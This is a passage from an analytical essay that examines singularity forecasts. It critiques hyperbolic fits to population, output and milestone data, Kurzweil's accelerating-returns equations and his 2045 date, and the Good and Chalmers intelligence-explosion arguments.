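| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, roughly tripling every 3,000 years | never |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 CE | faster than exponential | in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | close to hyperbolic | in 2030 |
| since 2000 | slowing towards a peak | never |

If the first pattern had continued, there would be about 0.2 billion people today, and if the second had, about 0.8 billion. In the second and third periods, his growth law has two terms, *N*′ = *N*/*τ* + *N*²/*C*, where *τ* and *C* are constants. The first term dominates while population is small, so growth is nearly exponential, but once population is large the second dominates and the curve becomes a hyperbola. Both constants changed around 1693, when the number of people added each year quadrupled.

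A forecaster in Elizabeth I's time who fitted Yakovenko's second pattern would have predicted an infinite population in 3130, which is 1,100 years after the date in the 1960 paper rather than 110. The results differ partly because the researchers used different estimates of past populations, and partly because a single curve averages over a break that two curves can show. The thirty-year figure for Napoleon is easier to believe, since the third pattern was already a century old in his time.

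Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for every additional billion people. This shows that both began to climb at the same time and rose together, but it doesn't show whether one caused the other. Better technology could have raised both. Population and energy use would also have risen together in Kremer's account, where more people produce more inventions and inventions support more people.

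He dates the end of the hyperbola to about 2000, when 1/*N* began to bend away from the straight line. To describe the bend, he changes the formula to

*N* = *C*/√((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32² makes almost no difference, and the formula behaves like the old hyperbola. Near 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the formula gives a peak instead of infinity. He expects some such change because, on a hyperbola, the time population takes to grow substantially equals the time left before the singularity. Three hundred years before the singularity, for example, it is 300 years. Once that time is about as long as a human life, the pattern should break, much as patterns in a turbulent fluid break down at very small scales.

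That is an analogy with physics, and it doesn't explain why people began to have fewer children. But biology does impose a limit of this kind. Under the 1960 formula, the population's doubling time would have fallen below nine months in about May 2025. Because about half of all people are male, doubling that fast would have required every woman and girl on Earth to bear twins and nobody to die. Growth slowed long before it met this limit. Sandberg reports that the cybernetician Francis Heylighen explains the slowdown as a shift from having many children to investing more in each. On this account, the feedback between people and technology continues, but it depends more on what each person contributes and less on the number of people.

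The new formula fits three centuries of data well, but its forecast already looks too low. It gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The Statistics Times estimate of the current population is already above that peak. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but growth of 0.83 per cent a year would take his 8.062 billion for 2023 to about 8.26 billion by 2026. His formula also implies growth of only about 0.4 per cent in 2026, half the estimated rate.

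Other forecasters expect a later and higher peak. Foxen (2024), in *Growing or shrinking?*, reports the official projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw (2026) fits a different curve to the period of slowing growth and gets a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. All three forecasts incorporate the slowdown in growth, but their peaks differ by about half a century in date and four billion people in size. The hyperbola cannot settle which is right, because all three are consistent with the same past growth.

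Even the date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity is less certain than a single fit suggests. The physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 to population figures up to 2000. According to Yakovenko, each date gave a decent fit with a slightly different exponent (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14). Three centuries of hyperbolic data therefore left the date uncertain by twenty years when it was thirty to fifty years away. Yakovenko prefers 2030 because only that date works with his formula for the years since 2000.

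### World output

The economy could keep accelerating even if population growth slowed, since a richer population may produce more with fewer people. World output is therefore the natural measure to examine next.

David Roodman, who worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, modeled the growth of world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted his model to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, output tends to grow at a rate that depends on its present level, and random shocks push it above or below that path. When the fitted model is run forward many times, output becomes infinite in nearly all of the simulated futures, with a median date of 2047.

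The randomness improves on the 1960 method because a random model can be used to estimate how unusual a century of poor growth would be, whereas a smooth hyperbola is wrong as soon as one occurs. Roodman took the result as a sign that growth over the very long run has been unstable and that another great acceleration is possible, though he did not expect output to become infinite.

The main difficulty is that the growth rate of world output stopped rising in the 1960s, at about the same time as the growth rate of population. Roodman's model can treat this as a run of bad luck within an accelerating trend, but luck is a poor explanation if Kremer's feedback caused the acceleration. That feedback requires extra output to lead to more people, and so more inventors, but richer parents now tend to have fewer children. The median date of 2047 therefore depends on something else replacing the inventors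 that population growth would have supplied.

The economist Robin Hanson read the same kind of record as a series of steps. Sandberg describes how he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential modes, each with its own constant growth rate:

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
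| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% |

The last rate is several times the world economy's growth rate in recent decades. Hanson's best fit blends the modes, so growth approaches each new rate gradually. The 6.3-year doubling time seems to be the pace the industrial mode was approaching, rather than one anyone has recorded. A hyperbola fit his series less well than the modes did.

On Hanson's account, rapid growth comes from changes in the mode of growth, and the industrial economy does not lead to an infinity. Each change takes less time than one doubling under the old mode. The change from hunting to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 140 times faster. Another change of that size would make output double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought this might happen during the twenty-first century if each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings.

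That assumption brings his account much closer to the hyperbola. Suppose that every mode lasts for ten doublings and that each is 144 times faster than the one before. The mode after industry would then last about 160 days, the next about a day, and the one after that about eleven minutes. All of the infinitely many modes after industry would be over in less than six months. An endless series of exponential modes would therefore be a finite-time singularity, even though growth within each mode is steady. Hanson's modes avoid the infinity only if the series stops somewhere, and two recorded changes of mode are not enough to tell whether it does.

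Roodman's and Hanson's fits both depend on estimates for distant periods when nobody measured population or output. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that population estimates for ancient and medieval times are too unreliable to show whether growth was already speeding up. Without those estimates, a single large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution fits the record about as well as a hyperbola does, and it gives much less reason to expect another acceleration.

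Using output instead of population does not avoid this problem. For most of history, estimates of world output are little more than population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person, so errors in the population estimates carry over. The longer series also provide less evidence than their length suggests. If compilers filled the gaps between a few rough guesses with smooth curves, a series spanning twelve thousand years contains far fewer real observations than points on the graph.

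Yakovenko's results partly support Garfinkel. The break around 1700 is what one would expect if industry changed the pattern of growth, and fitting a single hyperbola to all of history would hide it. But Yakovenko also finds faster-than-exponential growth for more than four thousand years before the break. This finding relies on the early estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. Fitting more curves to the same estimates could not settle the question, but better archaeological evidence could.

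### Curves made of milestones

Some writers have gone back much further by counting events instead of people or goods. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled a list of milestones from the origin of the Galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and Kurzweil plotted it in *The Singularity Is Near*. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the list into a growth curve. He took the gap between each milestone and the next, and divided one by that gap to get a rate of milestones per year. The best fit was

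rate = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)

The fitted curve gives one milestone a century around 1829 and one every thousand years around the year 29. It fit the data almost perfectly over billions of years. A second list, compiled independently by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, gave a singularity date of 2027. Korotayev also noticed that Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, although the curve Kurzweil published was a hyperbola.

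These results are astonishing if the milestones are a fair sample of what happened. But a hyperbola can also come from the way people remember the past. Suppose a historian picks one important event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on down to the last ten years. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the rate of events rises tenfold at each step. The result is an exact hyperbola that becomes infinite at the time of writing. A historian who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have found a singularity at about that date.

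For the same reason, the agreement between Modis and Panov is weaker evidence than it looks. They used different sources and did not know of each other's work, so neither copied the other. But both were writing at the start of the twenty-first century and knew far more about recent events than about old ones. If that difference in knowledge produces the curve, two independent lists from the same decade should give nearly the same date. Sandberg similarly warns that recent events in such series seem more dramatic, that it is easy to choose points that fit one's expectations, and that people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to look for one.

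The result also depends on the choice of curve. Modis fitted an S-curve to his list and placed the present about halfway up. Kurzweil concluded from the same list that the rate of change doubles every decade, and Korotayev found a hyperbola. Other lists give different dates. Gerald Hawkins's equation for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, rests on five data points and converges on 2053. One study of economic crises gives about 2080. D. J. LePoire's study of discoveries in physics puts the steepest point in 1925, which would put the singularity in physics about a century ago.

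Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029 either. He sees no reason for technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around then, and thinks the date is more likely to mark an inflexion point, after which change will slow down. This slowdown doesn't follow from his curve, because a hyperbola has no inflexion point, so he has to add it separately, as Yakovenko did for population.

### What an infinity in a fitted curve means

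The people who fit such curves disagree about what the infinity tells them, even though few expect it to happen.

Johansen and Sornette draw the strongest conclusion. Their curves combine hyperbolic growth with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, a pattern physicists know from materials about to break. According to Sandberg, they conclude that the change of regime will irreversibly end the present era and that no new technology of the familiar kind can prevent this. They reason that innovation is part of the feedback, so more of it only brings the date closer.

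This last argument is good but limited. If inventions make growth accelerate, another invention of the same kind will not slow it down. But the argument might still fail, because some inventions change what people want. Better contraception, for example, is a new technology that slowed growth.

The history of population better fits Sandberg's reading that an infinity marks only the limit of a model's validity. A change of regime did come, as Johansen and Sornette would have expected, but it began in the 1960s, more than sixty years before the 2026 date in the 1960 paper, and it came gradually, as families became smaller. No one could have deduced the timing or the cause from the formula, only that growth had to depart from the curve before 2026.

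That was still worth knowing in 1960, when population had been speeding up for centuries and many people might have assumed that it would go on doing so. But it is much less than a forecast, because the date at which the curve reaches infinity does not show whether growth will end gently or terribly. Meyer and Vallee, also in Sandberg's survey, found hyperbolic growth in several technologies and expected it to end in either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. In a model by Rein Taagepera, hyperbolic population growth can give way to very different futures. If resources run short first, population levels off and then probably falls. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while. If population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth becomes double exponential.

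In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In physics, a resistive term represents something like friction. Benford explained that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and power failures would interrupt any group that tried to take off on its own. Michael Nielsen, another physicist, replied on a mailing list that a superintelligence might find ways around such obstacles, and that an interruption might only be temporary.

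Benford's remark needs a condition to hold mathematically. Under the law *P*′ = 0.03*P*², a measure *P* that starts at 1 becomes infinite in year 33. Adding a resistance proportional to *P* that cancels half the initial growth gives *P*′ = 0.03*P*² − 0.015*P*, and *P* still becomes infinite, in year 46. The resistance grows with *P* but the feedback grows with *P*², so the resistance matters less and less. To remove the infinity, resistance has to grow at least about as fast as the feedback. A term proportional to *P*³ would be enough, however small it was at first.

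If a system twice as large has twice as many glitches and power failures, they only delay the singularity, but if they multiply much faster than the system grows, they prevent it. Benford was right that a term that prevents the singularity always exists, and probably right that one is always present in the real world. But, as with the earlier hyperbola that had a distant ceiling, that term may not matter until the measure has grown enormously.

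### Light speed and the size of the world

The speed of light limits how fast any civilisation can grow. Within *t* years, people or their machines can reach at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. As Sandberg points out, the volume of that sphere grows only with the cube of time. Anything that depends on matter, energy or room cannot grow faster than that in the long run.

Exponential growth reaches this limit surprisingly soon. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year would expand by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 6,200 years. Light would cross only a small part of one galaxy in that time. Long before then, growth would either have to slow down or no longer depend on the amount of matter.

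Cubic growth would still satisfy the eventual reading of "arbitrarily close to vertical" when steepness means slope. The sphere's surface keeps expanding, so each year adds more volume than the year before, and the slope eventually exceeds any number. But the growth rate is 3/*t*, so a civilisation expanding at the speed of light in all directions would grow by only 0.3 per cent a year after a thousand years and 0.003 per cent after a hundred thousand. Even this may overestimate growth, because the expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating. If that continues, distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach and the total amount of available matter will be finite, so its growth will not satisfy the eventual reading either.

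The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information can fit into a region of a given size that contains a given amount of energy. For a system of one kilogram and one metre, Sandberg gives about 10^43 bits. He calls such limits very wide and says that at most they exclude infinite storage. They are wide compared with present needs, but a one-terabyte drive of the same weight would reach the bound after its capacity doubled about a hundred times, which would take two centuries if storage doubles every two years.

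These limits rule out the fixed-date reading for any physical quantity. Before any given date, people can reach only a finite region with a finite amount of energy, so the number of people, machines or stored bits cannot grow without bound by then. Limiting a quantity's size does not by itself limit how fast it grows, since the cube-root curve becomes vertical while its value barely changes. But the growth of these quantities is also limited, because a finite number of producers, each needing a minimum time per unit, can add only a finite number of units in a year.

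Sandberg thinks the case is less clear for knowledge, culture or pure value, which may not need more matter to grow. He is right that nobody has shown that the value of a kilogram has a ceiling. Over a fixed period, though, the Bekenstein bound can limit value too. If a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, it can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. If a measure of value gives each of those states a finite number, one of those numbers is the largest, and value cannot exceed it within the period. Value could become infinite by a fixed date only if the measure gave some attainable state an infinite score, as tasks per failure does for a machine that never fails.

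## The singularity as accelerating change

The physical limits on growth do not undermine accelerating change, the best-known account of the singularity, because its curves are finite at every date. It is one of three schools Yudkowsky distinguished in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough for forecasters to predict the dates of future inventions, even the creation of AI.

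The core claim, that technological change accelerates, is modest because it would be true if each century brought just a few more inventions than the last. The strong claim requires a law of growth, and Kurzweil has proposed one.

### The law of accelerating returns

Sandberg sets out the law as Kurzweil stated it in 2001. In substance it has five premises:

1. Evolution uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its rate of progress grows exponentially.
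2. The returns of the process, such as its speed and cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially as well.
3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, more resources go into it, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and technology continues it.
5. Any one method, or paradigm, gives exponential growth until it has exhausted its potential. A new paradigm then takes over.

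The first premise assumes too much. Better tools do help to make better tools, but this feedback produces exponential growth only if the rate of improvement is exactly proportional to the current level of technology. The claim that growth is exponential therefore needs support from data.

The data behind the fifth premise are mostly about computers. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller, transistors replaced them. He expected flat chips to stop shrinking within about twelve years and three-dimensional computing to follow. The premise is a fair generalisation from four transitions, but it does not ensure that the next paradigm will be ready when the old one runs out.

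### The equations

Kurzweil gave his equations in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange of letters. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *N* the amount people spend on computing.

- Computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
- Knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people can afford: *W*′ = *c*₂*NV*.

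If spending stays constant, *W*′ is a constant times *W*, and both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. Kurzweil then let spending grow at its own exponential rate *k*, which gives

*W*′ = *ce*^(*kt*)·*W*

where *c* is the growth rate of knowledge at the start. The growth rate is now *ce*^(*kt*), which rises exponentially, so *W* follows a double exponential:

*W* = *W*₀·exp((*c*/*k*)(*e*^(*kt*) − 1))

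Kurzweil printed a different solution, which simplifies to exp(*Ct*²), and Sandberg repeats it. The growth rate of this curve rises linearly, so it outgrows every ordinary exponential but isn't a double exponential. The error doesn't affect whether a singularity occurs, because both formulas are finite at every date.

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers is a genuine double exponential. In year *y*, $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((*y*−1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. Extending the formula gives:

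| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10^58 | 4 months |
| 3000 | a number with 4.2 million digits | 3 minutes |

Even the values in the last rows are finite. They are absurd as forecasts, and Kurzweil did not present them that way. He expected growth to continue until machine intelligence had made nearly optimal use of the matter and energy nearby, and then to depend on how fast that intelligence could spread through space.

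Kurzweil has never claimed otherwise. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that before the middle of this century growth rates will be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical". His next sentence says that they will still be finite. The appearance is also relative to the observer, since he adds that this will be the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". People who had merged with their machines would think faster and could keep up. So his singularity is at most a threshold, set by how much change an ordinary person can follow. (He also writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", but the position of a knee depends on the scale of the chart.)

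### The feedback that Kurzweil left out

Kurzweil's third premise doesn't match his equations. The premise is that spending grows because computing has become more cost-effective. His example is the computer industry, which consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenue of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. But in the equations, spending grows by a fixed percentage each year whether or not knowledge advances.

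Sandberg objects that a more knowledgeable world could afford more computers. If spending rises in proportion to knowledge, then *W*′ is proportional to *W*², and growth becomes hyperbolic instead of double exponential.

Kurzweil had found the infinity himself in his exchange with More, when he let resources grow with knowledge, so that total computing power became *W*². Adding a constant for the work people do unaided gave *W*′ = *W*² + 1. The solution, starting from zero, is *W* = tan *t*, which becomes infinite at *t* = π/2. He found this outcome difficult to imagine, so he assumed that "the formulas stop just short of the point" at which the answer is infinite.

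That is a good reason to expect something to stop the growth, but not to prefer the double exponential, since a hyperbola with a distant ceiling also stays finite. A better defence is that spending on computing did grow at a fairly steady rate, and Kurzweil argued that even the Great Depression only slightly affected the economy's long-run growth. Assuming that such a trend will continue is reasonable in a ten-year forecast, but much less so in Kurzweil's, which is about a period when machines do most of the research and earn much of the money.

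Max More distinguished between a singularity as a "wall", beyond which nobody can say anything useful, and as a "surge", a historically brief transition that need not be anywhere near infinitely fast. Both he and Ray Kurzweil expected a surge. Kurzweil thought a wall implied infinite change, and conceded that the choice between wall and surge depended on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

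### Where 2045 comes from

Nothing special happens to a double exponential in 2045. Kurzweil gets the date by comparing machines with people. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then be spending at least $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
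3. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, so one year's machines will roughly equal humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

Kurzweil doesn't count the early 2030s as the singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough, so he waits until it reaches a factor of a billion. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) acknowledges that the date is partly his choice, writing "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045. AI Impacts asks why events in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, and finds no clear answer. A billion might serve as an upper bound, a ratio by which something drastic should surely have happened, but then 2045 would be the latest date for the singularity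 rather than the expected one.

The table shows how much depends on the ratio, assuming that the machines built in a year first equal humanity in 2031. The second column connects Kurzweil's two estimates with a steady exponential, and the others use slower growth.

| Chosen ratio of machines to people | Kurzweil's estimates | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
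| 1,000 | 2036 | 2041 | 2044 |
| 1 million | 2040 | 2051 | 2058 |
| 1 billion | 2045 | 2061 | 2071 |
| 1 trillion | 2050 | 2071 | 2084 |

The first column of dates requires computing power per dollar to double every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the actual doubling time at about a year, so the date depends on much further acceleration as well as on the ratio. He also wrote that by the end of the century machine intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Taken literally, that is only about fifty doublings after 2045, or one every thirteen months, so growth would be slower after the singularity than before it. The figures are surely too loose to take literally, but they show that the date depends very little on the shape of a curve.

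The date also appeared in print before this argument did. In the 2002 exchange, Kurzweil had already estimated "around 2045" because he expected machines to pass the Turing test in 2029, and biotechnology, nanotechnology and other trends to need some years after that to mature. (In the Turing test, a machine has to converse so well that judges can't tell it from a person.) In the question-and-answer piece of 2005, he says that the singularity will come when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. That is a condition on the speed of change, and there is no obvious reason it should first be met when the ratio reaches a billion.

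AI Impacts also found smaller gaps. The calculation compares all living brains with the machines built in one year, when the natural comparison is with all the machines in use, and it covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, but argues that software will come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners is doubling every year. AI Impacts replies that his argument shows that software is developing fast in some sense, but not that it will be ready by any given year.

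More worried instead that the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Kurzweil answered that people now adopt new technologies more quickly too. Faster adoption shortens the delay, but the singularity would still come only as fast as the slowest development it requires, and Kurzweil derives his date from one of the fastest, computing power per dollar.

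### What Kurzweil has said since

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045. He calls "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence, and says again that rates of change will not become infinite. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he also stands by 2029 for human-level AI.

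The predicted size of the change has varied more than its date. In an earlier interview, in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a billionfold increase in people's effective intelligence. The 2024 book describes people adding millions of times the computing power of their own brains, and its cover gives a millionfold increase by 2045. These aren't quite the same quantity as the ratio in the 2005 calculation, so Kurzweil may not have changed his mind. But with yearly doublings, growth from a millionfold to a billionfold would take about ten years, and both figures have been given for 2045.

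The book's figures can also be used to check the curve. A dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in some eighteen years, or one every 16 months. A doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000, and Kurzweil's double exponential formula about 220,000. Growth was very large, but only about a twentieth of what was forecast.

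There is little sign of the second level of exponential growth either. Kurzweil describes his chart of computing power per dollar since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where a double exponential would bend upwards. *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, quotes him as putting the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months. The pace since 2005 has been slightly faster than this average, so it may have picked up somewhat, but by far less than the formula requires.

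This is mixed evidence for the strong claim of accelerating change. Very few forecasts made in 2005 about anything in 2023 could have predicted so large an increase to within a factor of twenty. But progress that should have taken thirteen or fourteen years took about eighteen. The same percentage error would matter much more over the forty years from 2005 to 2045.

### The dispute over milestones

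Kurzweil's fourth premise extends beyond computers to all of evolution. He supports it with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the time from each great event to the next. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To show that the gaps shrink regardless of who chooses the events, Kurzweil added fifteen other lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and then 28 milestones that Modis had made by grouping such events.

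Modis derived an S-curve from these milestones, with the present about halfway up. He assumed that each milestone raised the complexity of the world by an amount inversely proportional to the time until the next. Kurzweil used the same milestones to derive a rate of change that doubles every decade, and calculated from it that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. According to Sandberg, Modis replied by vigorously attacking Kurzweil's method, and disputed both the assumption that technological growth accelerates and the independence of the data.

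The objection about independence is strong. Kurzweil says that combining the lists removes the noise. Averaging does reduce errors that differ from list to list, such as disputed dates, but any bias that all the compilers share, such as knowing more about recent events, remains. The objection also weakens Modis's own curve. His measure of complexity turns closely spaced milestones into large jumps, so any crowding of recent events on the lists makes his curve steeper too.

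The rate of change cannot have doubled every decade across the whole chart. If it had, the gaps between milestones would have been a thousand times longer a century ago than now, and a million times longer two centuries ago. Kurzweil says only that the rate is doubling every decade "right now", so the doubling time must have been longer in the past. A shrinking doubling time fits the hyperbola that Korotayev found in the same data better than it fits an exponential.

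The logistic curve is harder to dismiss. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow one because the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as fewer remain. In his equation, *X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, knowledge *X* approaches a ceiling *K*. The curve is at first almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When knowledge reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, it is 1 per cent below the exponential on which it began, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 10 per cent below. The shortfall becomes obvious only near the halfway point, where it is 50 per cent. Twenty-eight rough milestones could hardly reveal a ceiling much earlier than that.

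If Modis is right, the singularity is the inflexion point, and it is happening about now. The gaps between milestones would start to lengthen, with as much of the growth in complexity ahead as behind. People would experience this as the start of a very long slowdown, which is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil expects.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and he expects growth as a whole to reach the limits of matter and energy. Both men therefore expect a ceiling, and they disagree about how high it is. The existing milestones can't settle that question, though the spacing of new ones could if people first agreed on which events of the last few decades belong on the list.

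### A predictable curve and an unpredictable future

Kurzweil grants that nobody can predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares technology to a gas. The path of a single molecule is unpredictable, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the temperature and pressure of the whole gas very reliably. He argues that the chaotic work of many inventors likewise adds up to a smooth trend.

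The comparison with a gas works best within a paradigm, where thousands of small improvements can average out. It is much weaker for the step from one paradigm to the next, because computing has had only five paradigms, and a delay in one would change the whole curve. A gas also obeys the same laws throughout, whereas Kurzweil expects machines to replace people as the inventors, which would change the process that produces the improvements.

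He is also drawn to the idea that the future is hard to predict. In 2005 he wrote that he had found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon. In a profile in the NZ Herald, he cites the steady rise in computing power as the reason to expect the singularity in about twenty years, but he also says "we can't anticipate" what a machine thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do.

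Smooth growth is compatible with at least the moderate claim that the future will be very strange. Someone could know how much computing power the world will have in 2060 without knowing what anyone will do with it, much as a paper manufacturer can forecast sales without knowing what people will write.

The strong claim that computing power will keep following its past trend conflicts with the strong claim that nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do. Computing power grows because people design better machines and pay for them. Once superhuman minds make those decisions, we can't assume the trend will continue if we can't predict their choices. They might speed it up enormously or lose interest in building computers. A forecaster could still trust the trend, but only until machines overtake human researchers. Kurzweil expects human-level machines in 2029, sixteen years before his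 predicted singularity in 2045, so the later date falls after that point.

Kurzweil's answer is that people will keep improving their own minds, so somebody will always understand the changes as they happen. Max More similarly described a prediction horizon that moves further out as people advance towards it. Even if both are right about the people of 2045, it does not follow that anyone in 2005 could have predicted the date of the singularity, since they would have had to make the forecast without those improvements.

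## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil expects machines to take over the research that improves computers, but he makes his forecast by extending a trend that human researchers produced. The intelligence-explosion account starts from machines doing that research. If machines become good enough at designing machines, they can build better designers, which can build still better ones. This could happen even if computing power had never followed a smooth curve.

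### Good's argument

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. (Most writers date the paper to 1965.) His argument has three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
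3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step needs more support than Good gave it. A machine might design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by also assuming that people designed the first such machine. It is therefore no better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

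But each improvement could be smaller than the last. If the first successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never exceeds the original designer's by more than about 21 per cent. Good's argument also lacks a growth rate. He expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his three steps don't specify whether a better machine would take a day or a century to design.

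### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that critics could say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
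2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

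Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a machine could copy human behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical helps run the brain, though he sees little evidence for it.

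He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) wrote that the latest language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of that older discussion, but that superintelligence had not followed.

The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a more faithful emulation would not be more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible, and Chalmers expects at least one of them to work.

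Max More doubted this step in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's paper. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He added that a machine that merely thinks fast does what a community of people can do by dividing the work. The idea of an extendible method partly meets his objection, because developers routinely revise the process that produced a piece of software and run it again, while people cannot do this with the process that built their brains. But More was attacking the assumption of an immediate jump, and he allowed that large improvements might take decades, which is all that Chalmers claims. The language models of 2025 are therefore evidence against the prediction that superintelligence would arrive within days of human-level AI, but hardly against Chalmers's claim.

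Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 49 such steps multiply intelligence a hundredfold. The thesis only needs to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

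In 1998, Robin Hanson gave reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen. People tend to make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average scores on intelligence tests rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers more capable for decades, but the engineers' tasks also became harder, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up.

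Chalmers acknowledges that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

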